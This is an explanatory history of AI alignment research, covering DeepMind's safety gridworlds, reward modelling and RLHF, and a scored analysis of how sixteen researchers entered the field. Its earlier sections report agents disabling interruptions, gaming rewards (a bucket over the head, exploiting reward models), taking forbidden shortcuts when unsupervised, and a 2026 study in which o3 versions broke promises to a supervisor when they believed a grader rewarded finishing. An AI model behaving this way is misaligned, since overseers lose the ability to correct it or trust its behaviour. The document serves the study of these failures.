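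Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents for a million steps in each environment. A2C, which adjusts its behaviour directly, learned to disable the interruptions. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, did not, which is what Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted for an agent based on Q-learning. But the prediction held only after the researchers changed their code slightly so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had proposed.

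In another environment, the feature that had made Rainbow safe made it fail. An agent on its way to some gold, worth 50 points, can stop to drink whisky for an extra 5. The whisky makes it move at random nine times in ten, so it takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning estimates what would happen if the agent always took the best action from then on, which ignores the random moves. When the researchers gave Rainbow Sarsa's update rule, it learned from what it actually did and avoided the whisky. Q-learning is therefore not always the safer choice, because it ignores the agent's own impairment as well as the human interference that designers want it to ignore.

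Both agents failed in the other four specification environments. They went back and forth over one square instead of completing a boat race. They took a forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was away, and pushed a box into a place from which they couldn't retrieve it. In a garden where the reward depended on how many tomatoes looked watered, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered. They also had trouble with robustness, sometimes running into a lake of lava when the researchers moved its edge by one square after training.

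Leike and colleagues accept that the failures on the specification problems were predictable and not the agents' fault, since no agent can be expected to maximise a score it never sees. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often deep learning systems go wrong. The environments were more useful for making the distinction between robustness and specification problems precise. An agent that keeps falling into lava loses reward, so both it and its designers have an incentive to make it more robust, but an agent with a faulty reward has no incentive to correct it. Leike and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should probably give specification problems priority.

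They also suggested solving the problem by learning the hidden score from people, as the 2017 preference experiments had begun to do. The small worlds are still in use, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits them with agents built on language models.

### From backflips to sentences

A year later, Leike, Krueger, Everitt, Legg and colleagues (2018) turned that suggestion into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed splitting the problem in two. A reward model would learn from people what the agent should achieve, and the agent would learn for itself how to achieve it. In principle, one good reward model would deal with all the specification problems, because it would give low reward to disabling an off switch or wearing a bucket.

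The programme assumes that a neural network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, much as networks learned to tell cats from dogs without anyone defining a cat. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Similarly, in computer science, finding a round trip that visits every point on a network exactly once can take enormous work, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging the answer "yes" is as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues thought that also asking for an explanation would usually restore the advantage, since checking an explanation is easier than writing one.

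Some results are too large or technical for a person to judge unaided. If an agent writes a novel, for example, someone has to read the whole book to give a single mark. In recursive reward modelling, agents that people have already trained on easier tasks help with the judging. One could summarise the plot, another could check the grammar and a third could follow how the characters develop. The person uses their reports to train the writing agent. The scheme is a form of Christiano's iterated amplification and, as in other forms, mistakes may build up from one round to the next. If nobody thinks to have some aspect of the book checked, such as whether the ending makes sense, the writing agent may do anything with it.

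Leike and colleagues wrote that an agent may exploit errors in the reward model, and called this possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They reproduced a graph from earlier Atari experiments in which researchers had frozen a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was applying the method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 774 million parameters. People picked the best of four continuations of a passage, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices using the 2017 formula, extended from two options to four. They then trained the language model to score well on the reward model using PPO, one of the algorithms Ziegler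 had built while retraining.

A language model that pursues the score alone soon stops writing language. In one test, with an automatic measure of cheerfulness as the reward, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" Ziegler and colleagues prevented this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for text $y$ in response to $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained produces $y$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the original model produced it. For summaries of news articles, $\beta$ was 0.1. If training has made a summary 100 times as likely as it was originally, the penalty is $0.1\times\ln 100$, or about 0.46. The researchers had scaled the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1, so the summary has to score nearly half a standard deviation higher to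 make up for the penalty. The penalty also keeps the model's text close to the kind the reward model can score reliably. Like the preference formula, it came from earlier machine learning research. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had used it for generating music and dialogue.

The method worked well for style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time for cheerful text and 86 per cent of the time for vivid description.

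Trained to summarise text with 60,000 comparisons, the model became what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles, and skipped greetings and other preamble. The people judging its summaries preferred them to summaries written by humans, by 96 per cent to 4 on Reddit posts and 84 to 16 on news. But they liked them slightly less than those of a program that copied the first three sentences of the source.

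Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained on human-written summaries, only 8 and 19 were accurate, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. The instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so copying may have been the easiest way for the model to follow them. But accuracy doesn't explain why people marked down the human summaries. The researchers suspected that some judges were looking for copied sentences because that was quick to check.

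This is a practical problem for the assumption that judging is easier than doing. Judging a summary well may be easier than writing one, but people under time pressure can instead judge a property that is easier to assess than quality, and the reward model then learns that property. Even the researchers, who were trying to judge carefully, agreed on the best of four summaries only about 60 per cent of the time.

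In a more alarming case, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model pursued the lowest possible ratings while still writing fluent English. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep, so nobody noticed until training had finished.

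Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for the research. It would make language models more capable, and it was a step towards schemes such as amplification, in which people and machines have to discuss complicated questions. In the same year, Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on human judgements for the first reason alone. This supports Christiano's view that somebody would have developed the method without him.

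Stiennon, Ziegler, Amodei and Christiano helped write a second OpenAI paper on summaries in 2020. In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* extended the method to all kinds of requests. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. By 2023, machine learning researchers routinely cited the papers on alignment. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), for example, cites the 2017 experiments and Leike's research programme alongside technical work on making feedback more efficient.

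### RLHF and the grader in 2026

Human preferences are now only one source of reward. Companies also use a great deal of reinforcement learning in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers, for instance by checking whether a program works. In both kinds of training, a model that does what people intend is hard to tell apart from one that does whatever its grader rewards, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

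Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour, worked with OpenAI to tell the two apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, made two copies of each, and trained both on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

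They then gave the copies a programming task that required a restricted tool, after having each one promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, but it broke its promise far more often when it believed the grader wanted the task done. A test that a model recognises as a test of honesty could therefore have ranked the late version as the more honest one.

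In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues explain why they needed two copies. A single copy might have changed its behaviour only because the subject had been brought to its attention, or because it inferred that its users wanted the same thing as the grader. They also checked the method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. On a question of programming style, that training raised the difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points. When they set the wishes of OpenAI's leaders against those of the users, with no grader involved, the differences in the o3 versions changed comparatively little during training, so it is unlikely that the model had simply become more obedient to everyone.

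The models were unreleased versions of o3 from a run intended to improve its abilities, without safety training, so the result doesn't show how often a finished product behaves this way. The strength of the trend also varied from one test to another. The run was not RLHF, but the study's definition of a grader includes a reward model, and the explanation is the same whether the score comes from a program or from a network trained on human choices. Alex Turner has objected that rewards need not become what an agent wants. He may be right, but in this run the model's behaviour came to depend on rewards more as training went on.

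It also weakens the remedy that worked in 2017. The agent that fired past the spider was visibly making a mistake, so a person who saw the clip could correct the reward model. If a model correctly predicts what its grader will reward, the grader sees nothing to correct, and more feedback may only improve the model's predictions. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for this during training, before a company releases the model.

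## Do these careers show recruitment or convergence?

Sixteen of the people who took up alignment or reliability work at labs and universities have left enough evidence to compare the recruitment and convergence accounts. Nine had a recorded concern about advanced AI before they first worked on deep learning, and two came to the subject afterwards. At face value that favours recruitment, but much of the evidence comes from interviewers who were looking for people worried about AI.

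### Sixteen careers scored

In the table below, "recalled" marks a date that depends on a later interview. The last column scores each person on the four tests in this order: whether worry or skill came first, why the person moved, whose problems they worked on, and who recruited them. R means the evidence fits recruitment, C means it fits convergence, M means it fits both or neither, and a dash means there is no good evidence.

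| Person | First recorded concern | Field then | First deep learning work | Stated reason for moving | Problems then worked on | Employer | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2008 thesis | Universal AI theory | After 2010 | AGI was coming, and safety work needed a concrete design | Human preferences, interruption | DeepMind (co-founder) | R M R – |
| Marcus Hutter | Unclear; safety papers from 2016 | Universal AI theory | By 2022 | None found | Reward tampering, what networks can learn | DeepMind | M – M R |
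| Laurent Orseau | 2011 paper on agents that seize their inputs | Universal AI theory | 2017 | None found | Interruption, search | DeepMind | M – R – |
| Tom Everitt | 2016 papers | Universal AI theory | 2017 | None found | Incentives, reward tampering | DeepMind | R – R – |
| Jan Leike | 2016 thesis (2012 recalled) | Universal AI theory | 2017 | Deep RL might lead to AGI | Reward models, shutdown | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | R R R R |
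| Paul Christiano | 2012 blog post | Mathematics, computing theory | 2016 | AGI might need no new ideas, and few people ran experiments | Reward models, amplification | OpenAI | R R R – |
| Jacob Hilton | Unclear; MIRI workshop problem, 2017 | Set theory | After April 2017 | None found | Human feedback, interpretability | OpenAI | – – M R |
| Nisan Stiennon | Unclear; MIRI workshop, 2016 | Working at Google | By 2019 | None found | Human feedback | OpenAI | – – M R |
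| Dario Amodei | 2013 meeting with MIRI | Biophysics | By 2017 | None found | *Concrete Problems*, human feedback | OpenAI, Anthropic | R – M – |
| Nicholas Joseph | 2016 (recalled) | Computer science, planning on economics | 2017 | Fear of advanced AI | Models that write code, then pre-training | OpenAI, Anthropic | R R M R |
| David Krueger | By 2013 (recalled) | Prospective graduate student | 2013 | Fear of human extinction | Neural networks, later reward models | Universities | R R M C |
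| Rohin Shah | 2017 | Program synthesis | By 2018 | Aligned AI seemed very important | Learning what people want | CHAI, DeepMind | R R R R |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Undated | AI policy | By 2018 | None found | Continual learning, uncertainty, later reward gaming | Oxford, DeepMind | – – M C |
| Daniel Ziegler | Before 2018 (recalled) | Formal verification | 2018 | To test the kind of AI people would probably build | Human feedback | OpenAI | R R M R |
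| Catherine Olsson | After joining OpenAI in 2016 | Software engineering | After 2016 | Prestige and pay | Game-playing agents, adversarial examples | OpenAI, Google Brain | C M C C |
| Pushmeet Kohli | After joining DeepMind around 2017 | Machine learning | By 2017 | AI systems need stress-testing | Robustness | DeepMind | C C C M |

Amodei's row in the table relies on a record from the time, MIRI (2014), which lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He was one of three members of the effective altruism movement who met MIRI's staff in October 2013 to argue about strategy. The table omits Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science student who also took part, and Richard Ngo, because their first work in deep learning is hard to date.

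| Test | Recruitment | Convergence | Both or neither | No good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry or skill first | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reason for moving | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Problems worked on | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Who recruited them | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Only Leike and Shah fit the recruitment account on every test. Nearly half the group gave no reason for moving, and half worked on problems that do not clearly belong to either side, partly because learning from human feedback grew out of both robotics and alignment. Counting it as an alignment problem would move Hilton, Stiennon and Ziegler into the first column, raising the total there from six to nine. Legg scores M for his reason because he wanted to build AGI as well as make it safe.

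### What interviews do to the sample

Suppose that 90 per cent of people entering the field worry first if the recruitment account is true, and 30 per cent do if the convergence account is true. Nobody has measured these figures, but they are enough to show how the inference works. Each person who worried first is then three times as likely under recruitment as under convergence. For five such people, chosen at random, the evidence favours recruitment by

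$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^5=3^5=243\text{ to }1.$$

If somebody picked the five because they had worried first, all five would fit whichever account was true, so each fraction would become 1/1 and the evidence would favour neither side.

The real sample is probably somewhere in between. Leike, Joseph, Ziegler, Olsson and Kohli all explained themselves to 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to reduce risks from AI, and others spoke to the Future of Life Institute or to podcasts about alignment. If such interviewers are ten times as likely to choose someone who worried first, the share of worried people among those they interview is

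$$\frac{0.9\times 10}{0.9\times 10+0.1}\approx 0.989\quad\text{under recruitment},\qquad \frac{0.3\times 10}{0.3\times 10+0.7}\approx 0.811\quad\text{under convergence}.$$

These are so close that five worried interviewees favour recruitment by only 2.7 to 1.

People who did not worry first also count as evidence. Without any selection, each is seven times as likely under convergence (70 per cent against 10), so the nine people in the table who worried first and the two who did not favour recruitment by $3^9/7^2$, or about 400 to 1. With the tenfold selection, the same eleven people favour convergence by about 50 to 1, because interviewers who strongly preferred people who worried first would rarely pick anyone else unless the others were common. Neither figure should be taken literally, since Olsson and Kohli are in the table as contrasts. But a plausible change in the assumption about how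 interviewers choose people would reverse the result.

Published papers can mislead in the other direction. In January 2014 Steinhardt advised MIRI on how to interest other researchers in AI safety. According to MIRI's notes (2014), he would have pointed to poorly engineered systems and argued that people were coming to rely on autonomous machines, so researchers needed to learn to avoid unacceptable software errors. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, replied that he had once drafted a similar paper, though some people were not excited by it. Someone who feared extinction could therefore write a paper that mentioned only reliability, because the audience would accept that. Farquhar's early papers would look the same whether he did this or was simply interested in uncertainty.

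### Were the theorists already in machine learning?

Five people in the table came from universal AI theory, a theory of reinforcement learning, so they were arguably machine learning researchers all along. Leike himself once described his doctorate as machine learning.

Using machine learning in general as the dividing line changes the result of the first test. Legg had worked on Solomonoff's mathematics by 1997, before any record of his worry, and Everitt wrote about universal induction three years before his first papers on safety, so both would move to the convergence column. So would Orseau and Hutter, who had worked on learning agents for years before they wrote about how such agents might go wrong. The count goes from nine against two to seven against six. It becomes six against seven if Leike is also classified by his thesis instead of his recollection of 2012.

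However, the convergence account holds both that people had the skill first and that they came to alignment through work on reliability. None of these theorists came that way. They were studying idealised agents of unlimited ability, and some became worried by thinking about what such an agent would do. Legg was thinking about AGI from about 2001, when hardly anyone in machine learning took it seriously. He was trained in the field, but his worry did not come from repeated failures in a system he had built.

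Deep learning is probably the more useful dividing line for the history of alignment. It separates people who could run experiments on the systems of the 2010s, as the labs' safety teams needed, from people who could not. But the choice of line matters enough that any count of alignment researchers who came from "outside" should specify which field they were outside.

### The pull of deep learning

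A third explanation, which doesn't depend on worry or reliability, is that people from many fields joined the labs because deep learning was succeeding, the work was interesting, and the labs paid well. Olsson said this was why she joined OpenAI.

A computing theorist who turned to AI, as Christiano did, was making a common move. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) traced 3.7 million computer science researchers from 1990 to 2025 and counted 918,862 moves between AI, systems and theory. Of these moves, 53.81 per cent ended in AI. At most, the other 46.19 per cent were departures from AI, so moves into AI exceeded moves out of it by at least 70,000. Theory lost people steadily throughout the period.

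Newcomers also had an unusual opportunity. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) examined more than 5,000 scientists active at the leading machine learning conferences in the decade before deep learning's breakthrough in 2012. Those who were already successful or belonged to established teams were slower to adapt. Bao and colleagues suggest that the change opened up the field by making the old experts' knowledge less valuable. This may help explain why OpenAI could hire Ziegler after six weeks of study. Going to a company was also normal for people with these skills. According to *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), researchers who used deep learning were much more likely than others to leave universities for industry.

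The typical switcher in Lu and colleagues' data was in mid-career and moderately well established, whereas Leike, Everitt, Joseph and Ziegler all moved during or soon after their studies. But the method needs at least two papers to detect a change of field, so it would miss someone like Ziegler. It also covers only computer science, so it would miss a biophysicist's first move into AI.

The third explanation accounts well for when people moved. Christiano was writing about alignment in 2012, and Leike says he began reading about it that year, yet Christiano published nothing on deep learning until 2016 and Leike nothing until 2017. Worry alone had not made them switch in the years between. Leike says the successes of DQN and AlphaGo changed his mind. The same successes attracted thousands of people who were not worried at all.

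Deep learning's success made it the obvious field to enter, but does much less to explain what the nine did next. Someone drawn by success and salary would have had little reason to study whether an agent disables its off switch, or to leave OpenAI for a small non-profit in 2021, as Christiano did. For most of them, worry about AI seems to have determined what they worked on. Joseph is a partial exception, since he ended up making models more capable.

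### The theorists who stayed at MIRI

The closest thing to a comparison group is MIRI's researchers. They shared these theorists' worry about AI and saw the same breakthroughs, but most of them kept working on mathematics.

Their reason for staying away was not that they expected machine learning to fail. Muehlhauser said at the October 2013 meeting, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought a system built for safety from the start would have a very different design, as autopilot software does.

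Eliezer Yudkowsky was willing to use some machine learning. When Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might sell in 10 or 20 years, Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to put one into a Friendly AI if its learning method was well understood. He was much more nervous about learned components that chose actions, especially if those actions included rewriting the system itself. He thought a designer who began with a safe overall plan could be relaxed about many of the parts, but he was far gloomier about starting with a powerful system made of arbitrary parts and trying to add safety afterwards.

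Steinhardt asked why testing could not provide enough assurance. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted statistics when the next trial was like the earlier ones. If a thousand draws from the same barrel have all gone well, the chance that the next one fails is 1 in 1,002 by a standard rule. But a system's first action in the real world would not be like the ten thousand simulated tests it had passed, and its actions would be even less like them after it became superintelligent or changed its own code. DeepMind's agents faced a mild form of this problem when they met unfamiliar lava in small grid worlds.

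Amodei and Steinhardt were not convinced. Amodei thought an AI with an opaque vision system might well be able to understand that system's limitations. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in the process developers could add it. Building it in from the beginning would need the least technical work but much more effort to persuade people to do it. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. So the disagreement that later separated the labs' safety teams from MIRI already existed in 2013, before two of the people on the experimental side had published any of their well-known work on it. Christiano was on MIRI's side at the time, at least in his methods, since he was developing some mathematical logic that had come out of a MIRI workshop the year before.

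Five years later MIRI had seen AlphaGo and was, by its own account, somewhat alarmed at how fast machine learning was advancing. It responded by looking for something to replace deep learning's foundations. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explains that even great progress in making current systems robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". MIRI's researchers wanted to replace gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers, with a new basis for optimisation designed to be understandable from the start. They did not expect it to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or convenience.

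MIRI called its aim deconfusion, meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Its example was infinity. A ten-year-old, or the best mathematician of 1700, would be confused about how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, but a student today need not be, because later mathematicians worked out the concepts. MIRI thought that ideas such as "optimisation" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. It feared that engineers might produce minds without understanding them, as evolution did.

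The obvious reply was that such theory had a poor record with real systems. The head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work had looked for cases where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner, such as AIXI, had helped anyone design or repair an AI system, and found none. Leike had reached much the same view of his own theorems.

Neither worry about AI nor deep learning's success is enough to explain why people moved into the field, since MIRI's staff shared the worry and saw the success but didn't move. The people who moved also believed that deep learning systems could be made safe, or at least that trying would teach them something. Taste may also have played a part. MIRI says that most of its staff liked getting the foundations right and that it chose new colleagues partly for that, so people who doubted its approach would have been less likely to join or stay.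 Comparing the two groups therefore can't separate belief from temperament. Christiano had a taste for theory and spent four years on experiments anyway, but he is only one case.

### How critics and participants use the same histories

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat the origins of the AGI companies as evidence about ideology. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their argument as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. According to Torres, in *TESCREAL*, the race to build AGI emerged from the TESCREAL movement, which dates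 from the early 1990s and has older roots in eugenics.

The founding of DeepMind supports part of this, since Legg took his forecast from Ray Kurzweil and met an investor through the Singularity Institute's conference. But Legg, Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel each wanted something different from AGI, and Demis Hassabis, who ran the company, was never really part of their network. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label "TESCREAL" tells us anything. It does help to explain who could introduce whom to a rich investor, but it is a poor guide to motive because it groups people who joined a lab out of fear of AGI with people who were eager to have it.

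Career histories can't settle the claim about eugenics. None of the sixteen gave a eugenic reason for moving, but Gebru and Torres could answer that people inherit assumptions without knowing where they came from. Testing that would require comparing texts and ideas across a century.

These careers can more directly test the claim in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, that AI safety is an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines four things that hold this community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Of the eleven people in the table with evidence about recruitment, seven came in through contacts of roughly this kind. Joseph's route, from arguments at GiveWell to a message from 80,000 Hours, is close to that of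 the imaginary student at the start of the paper. Transformer found academics who remembered alignment as very fringe and compared its methods of persuasion to religious recruiting.

Shared ways of producing knowledge are harder to find. MIRI wrote proofs and software meant to clarify concepts, while Leike trained agents and Everitt drew diagrams of their incentives. Shah and Krueger disagree on whether there is a compelling argument for expecting disaster. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes Ahmed and colleagues as warning of a possible monoculture. But in the 2010s, at least, the members agreed on little beyond the importance of the problem. Ahmed and colleagues also chose to study the places that sustain the community, so they were bound to meet people who had entered through those places and to miss somebody like Kohli.

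More recent critics combine the two readings and apply them to policy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites both in arguing that AI safety is meant to protect only some people, and that companies wrote their frameworks for dangerous capabilities internally, without consulting affected communities. It adds that these frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and so which research can get funding. That may be right, but it needs evidence about how companies wrote the frameworks in the 2020s, and what Leike read as a student tells us little about that.

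*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives a different history. It traces AI safety and AI ethics to technology ethics, the social study of science, and safety engineering, and places their formal beginnings in the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems into use. This account fits Kohli well, but it leaves out Legg's thesis, which came several years earlier. Hardly any of the nine gave safety engineering as their reason for moving.

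MIRI claimed in its 2018 update that the idea of taking AI risk seriously spread to machine learning scientists only once its supporters had become less confused. It said that conversations on the subject went round in circles in 1998, but that twenty years later a 14-year-old could avoid this by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Joseph's experience fits this explanation, since he kept losing debates to people with well-prepared arguments. But Legg had predicted in 2011 that researchers would take the risks seriously when they expected AGI in their own lifetimes, and Leike's account of his move is about what machines had learned to do. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and DQN's *Nature* paper in 2015, so timing alone can't show whether better arguments or better machines made the difference. MIRI also had a reason to favor better arguments as the explanation, since that credited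 its own work.

### The missing denominator

Sixteen people are a small part of the field, which rough estimates put at about 300 full-time technical AI safety workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Finding out what share of them came through recruitment would require asking a representative sample when they began to worry about AI risk and when they began to train neural networks.

Existing surveys are relevant to this question but don't answer it. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) questioned about 125 alignment researchers, virtually all of whom they found by posting on LessWrong. Only about 40 per cent had been involved for two years or more, so most had arrived long after the careers in the table began. *What holds AI safety together?* maps 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, drawn from 200 papers that its compilers found partly through LessWrong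 and the related Alignment Forum. Both samples probably contain too many people who came to alignment through recruitment.

Better sampling would not entirely solve the problem, because the result also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that many writers define the field as concerned exclusively or mainly with catastrophe. A study that uses this definition will find that safety researchers worry about catastrophe, because it selects them for that concern. A definition broad enough to include every paper on noisy data, as in the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, makes the worry look less common.

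*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough base rate for AI researchers in general: only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry. At that rate, a random group of sixteen researchers would have only about a 39 per cent chance of including even one such person, so people who work on alignment are clearly not a random selection. This comparison does not show whether they were worried before they joined or picked up the worry from colleagues, as Olsson partly did.

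*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the safety researchers among them knew less empirical machine learning than the others, as one would expect if many had entered from outside the field. But the safety researchers made up only 9 per cent of the sample, or about ten people, and what they knew in 2025 may not reflect what they knew when they started.

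Conference papers suggest that the balance has changed. In 2019 the three leading machine learning conferences accepted nine papers on AI safety, five of which had links to organisations or funders that specialise in it. In 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, the total was 999. Of the 954 with a full text available, 150 (about 16 per cent) had such links. These counts rely on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts, and nine papers are too few to give a reliable percentage for 2019. Still, most of the growth has come from researchers without those links, which fits either convergence or the pull of a successful field. Some of them may have read *Superintelligence* before they trained a network, which a list of funders would not show.
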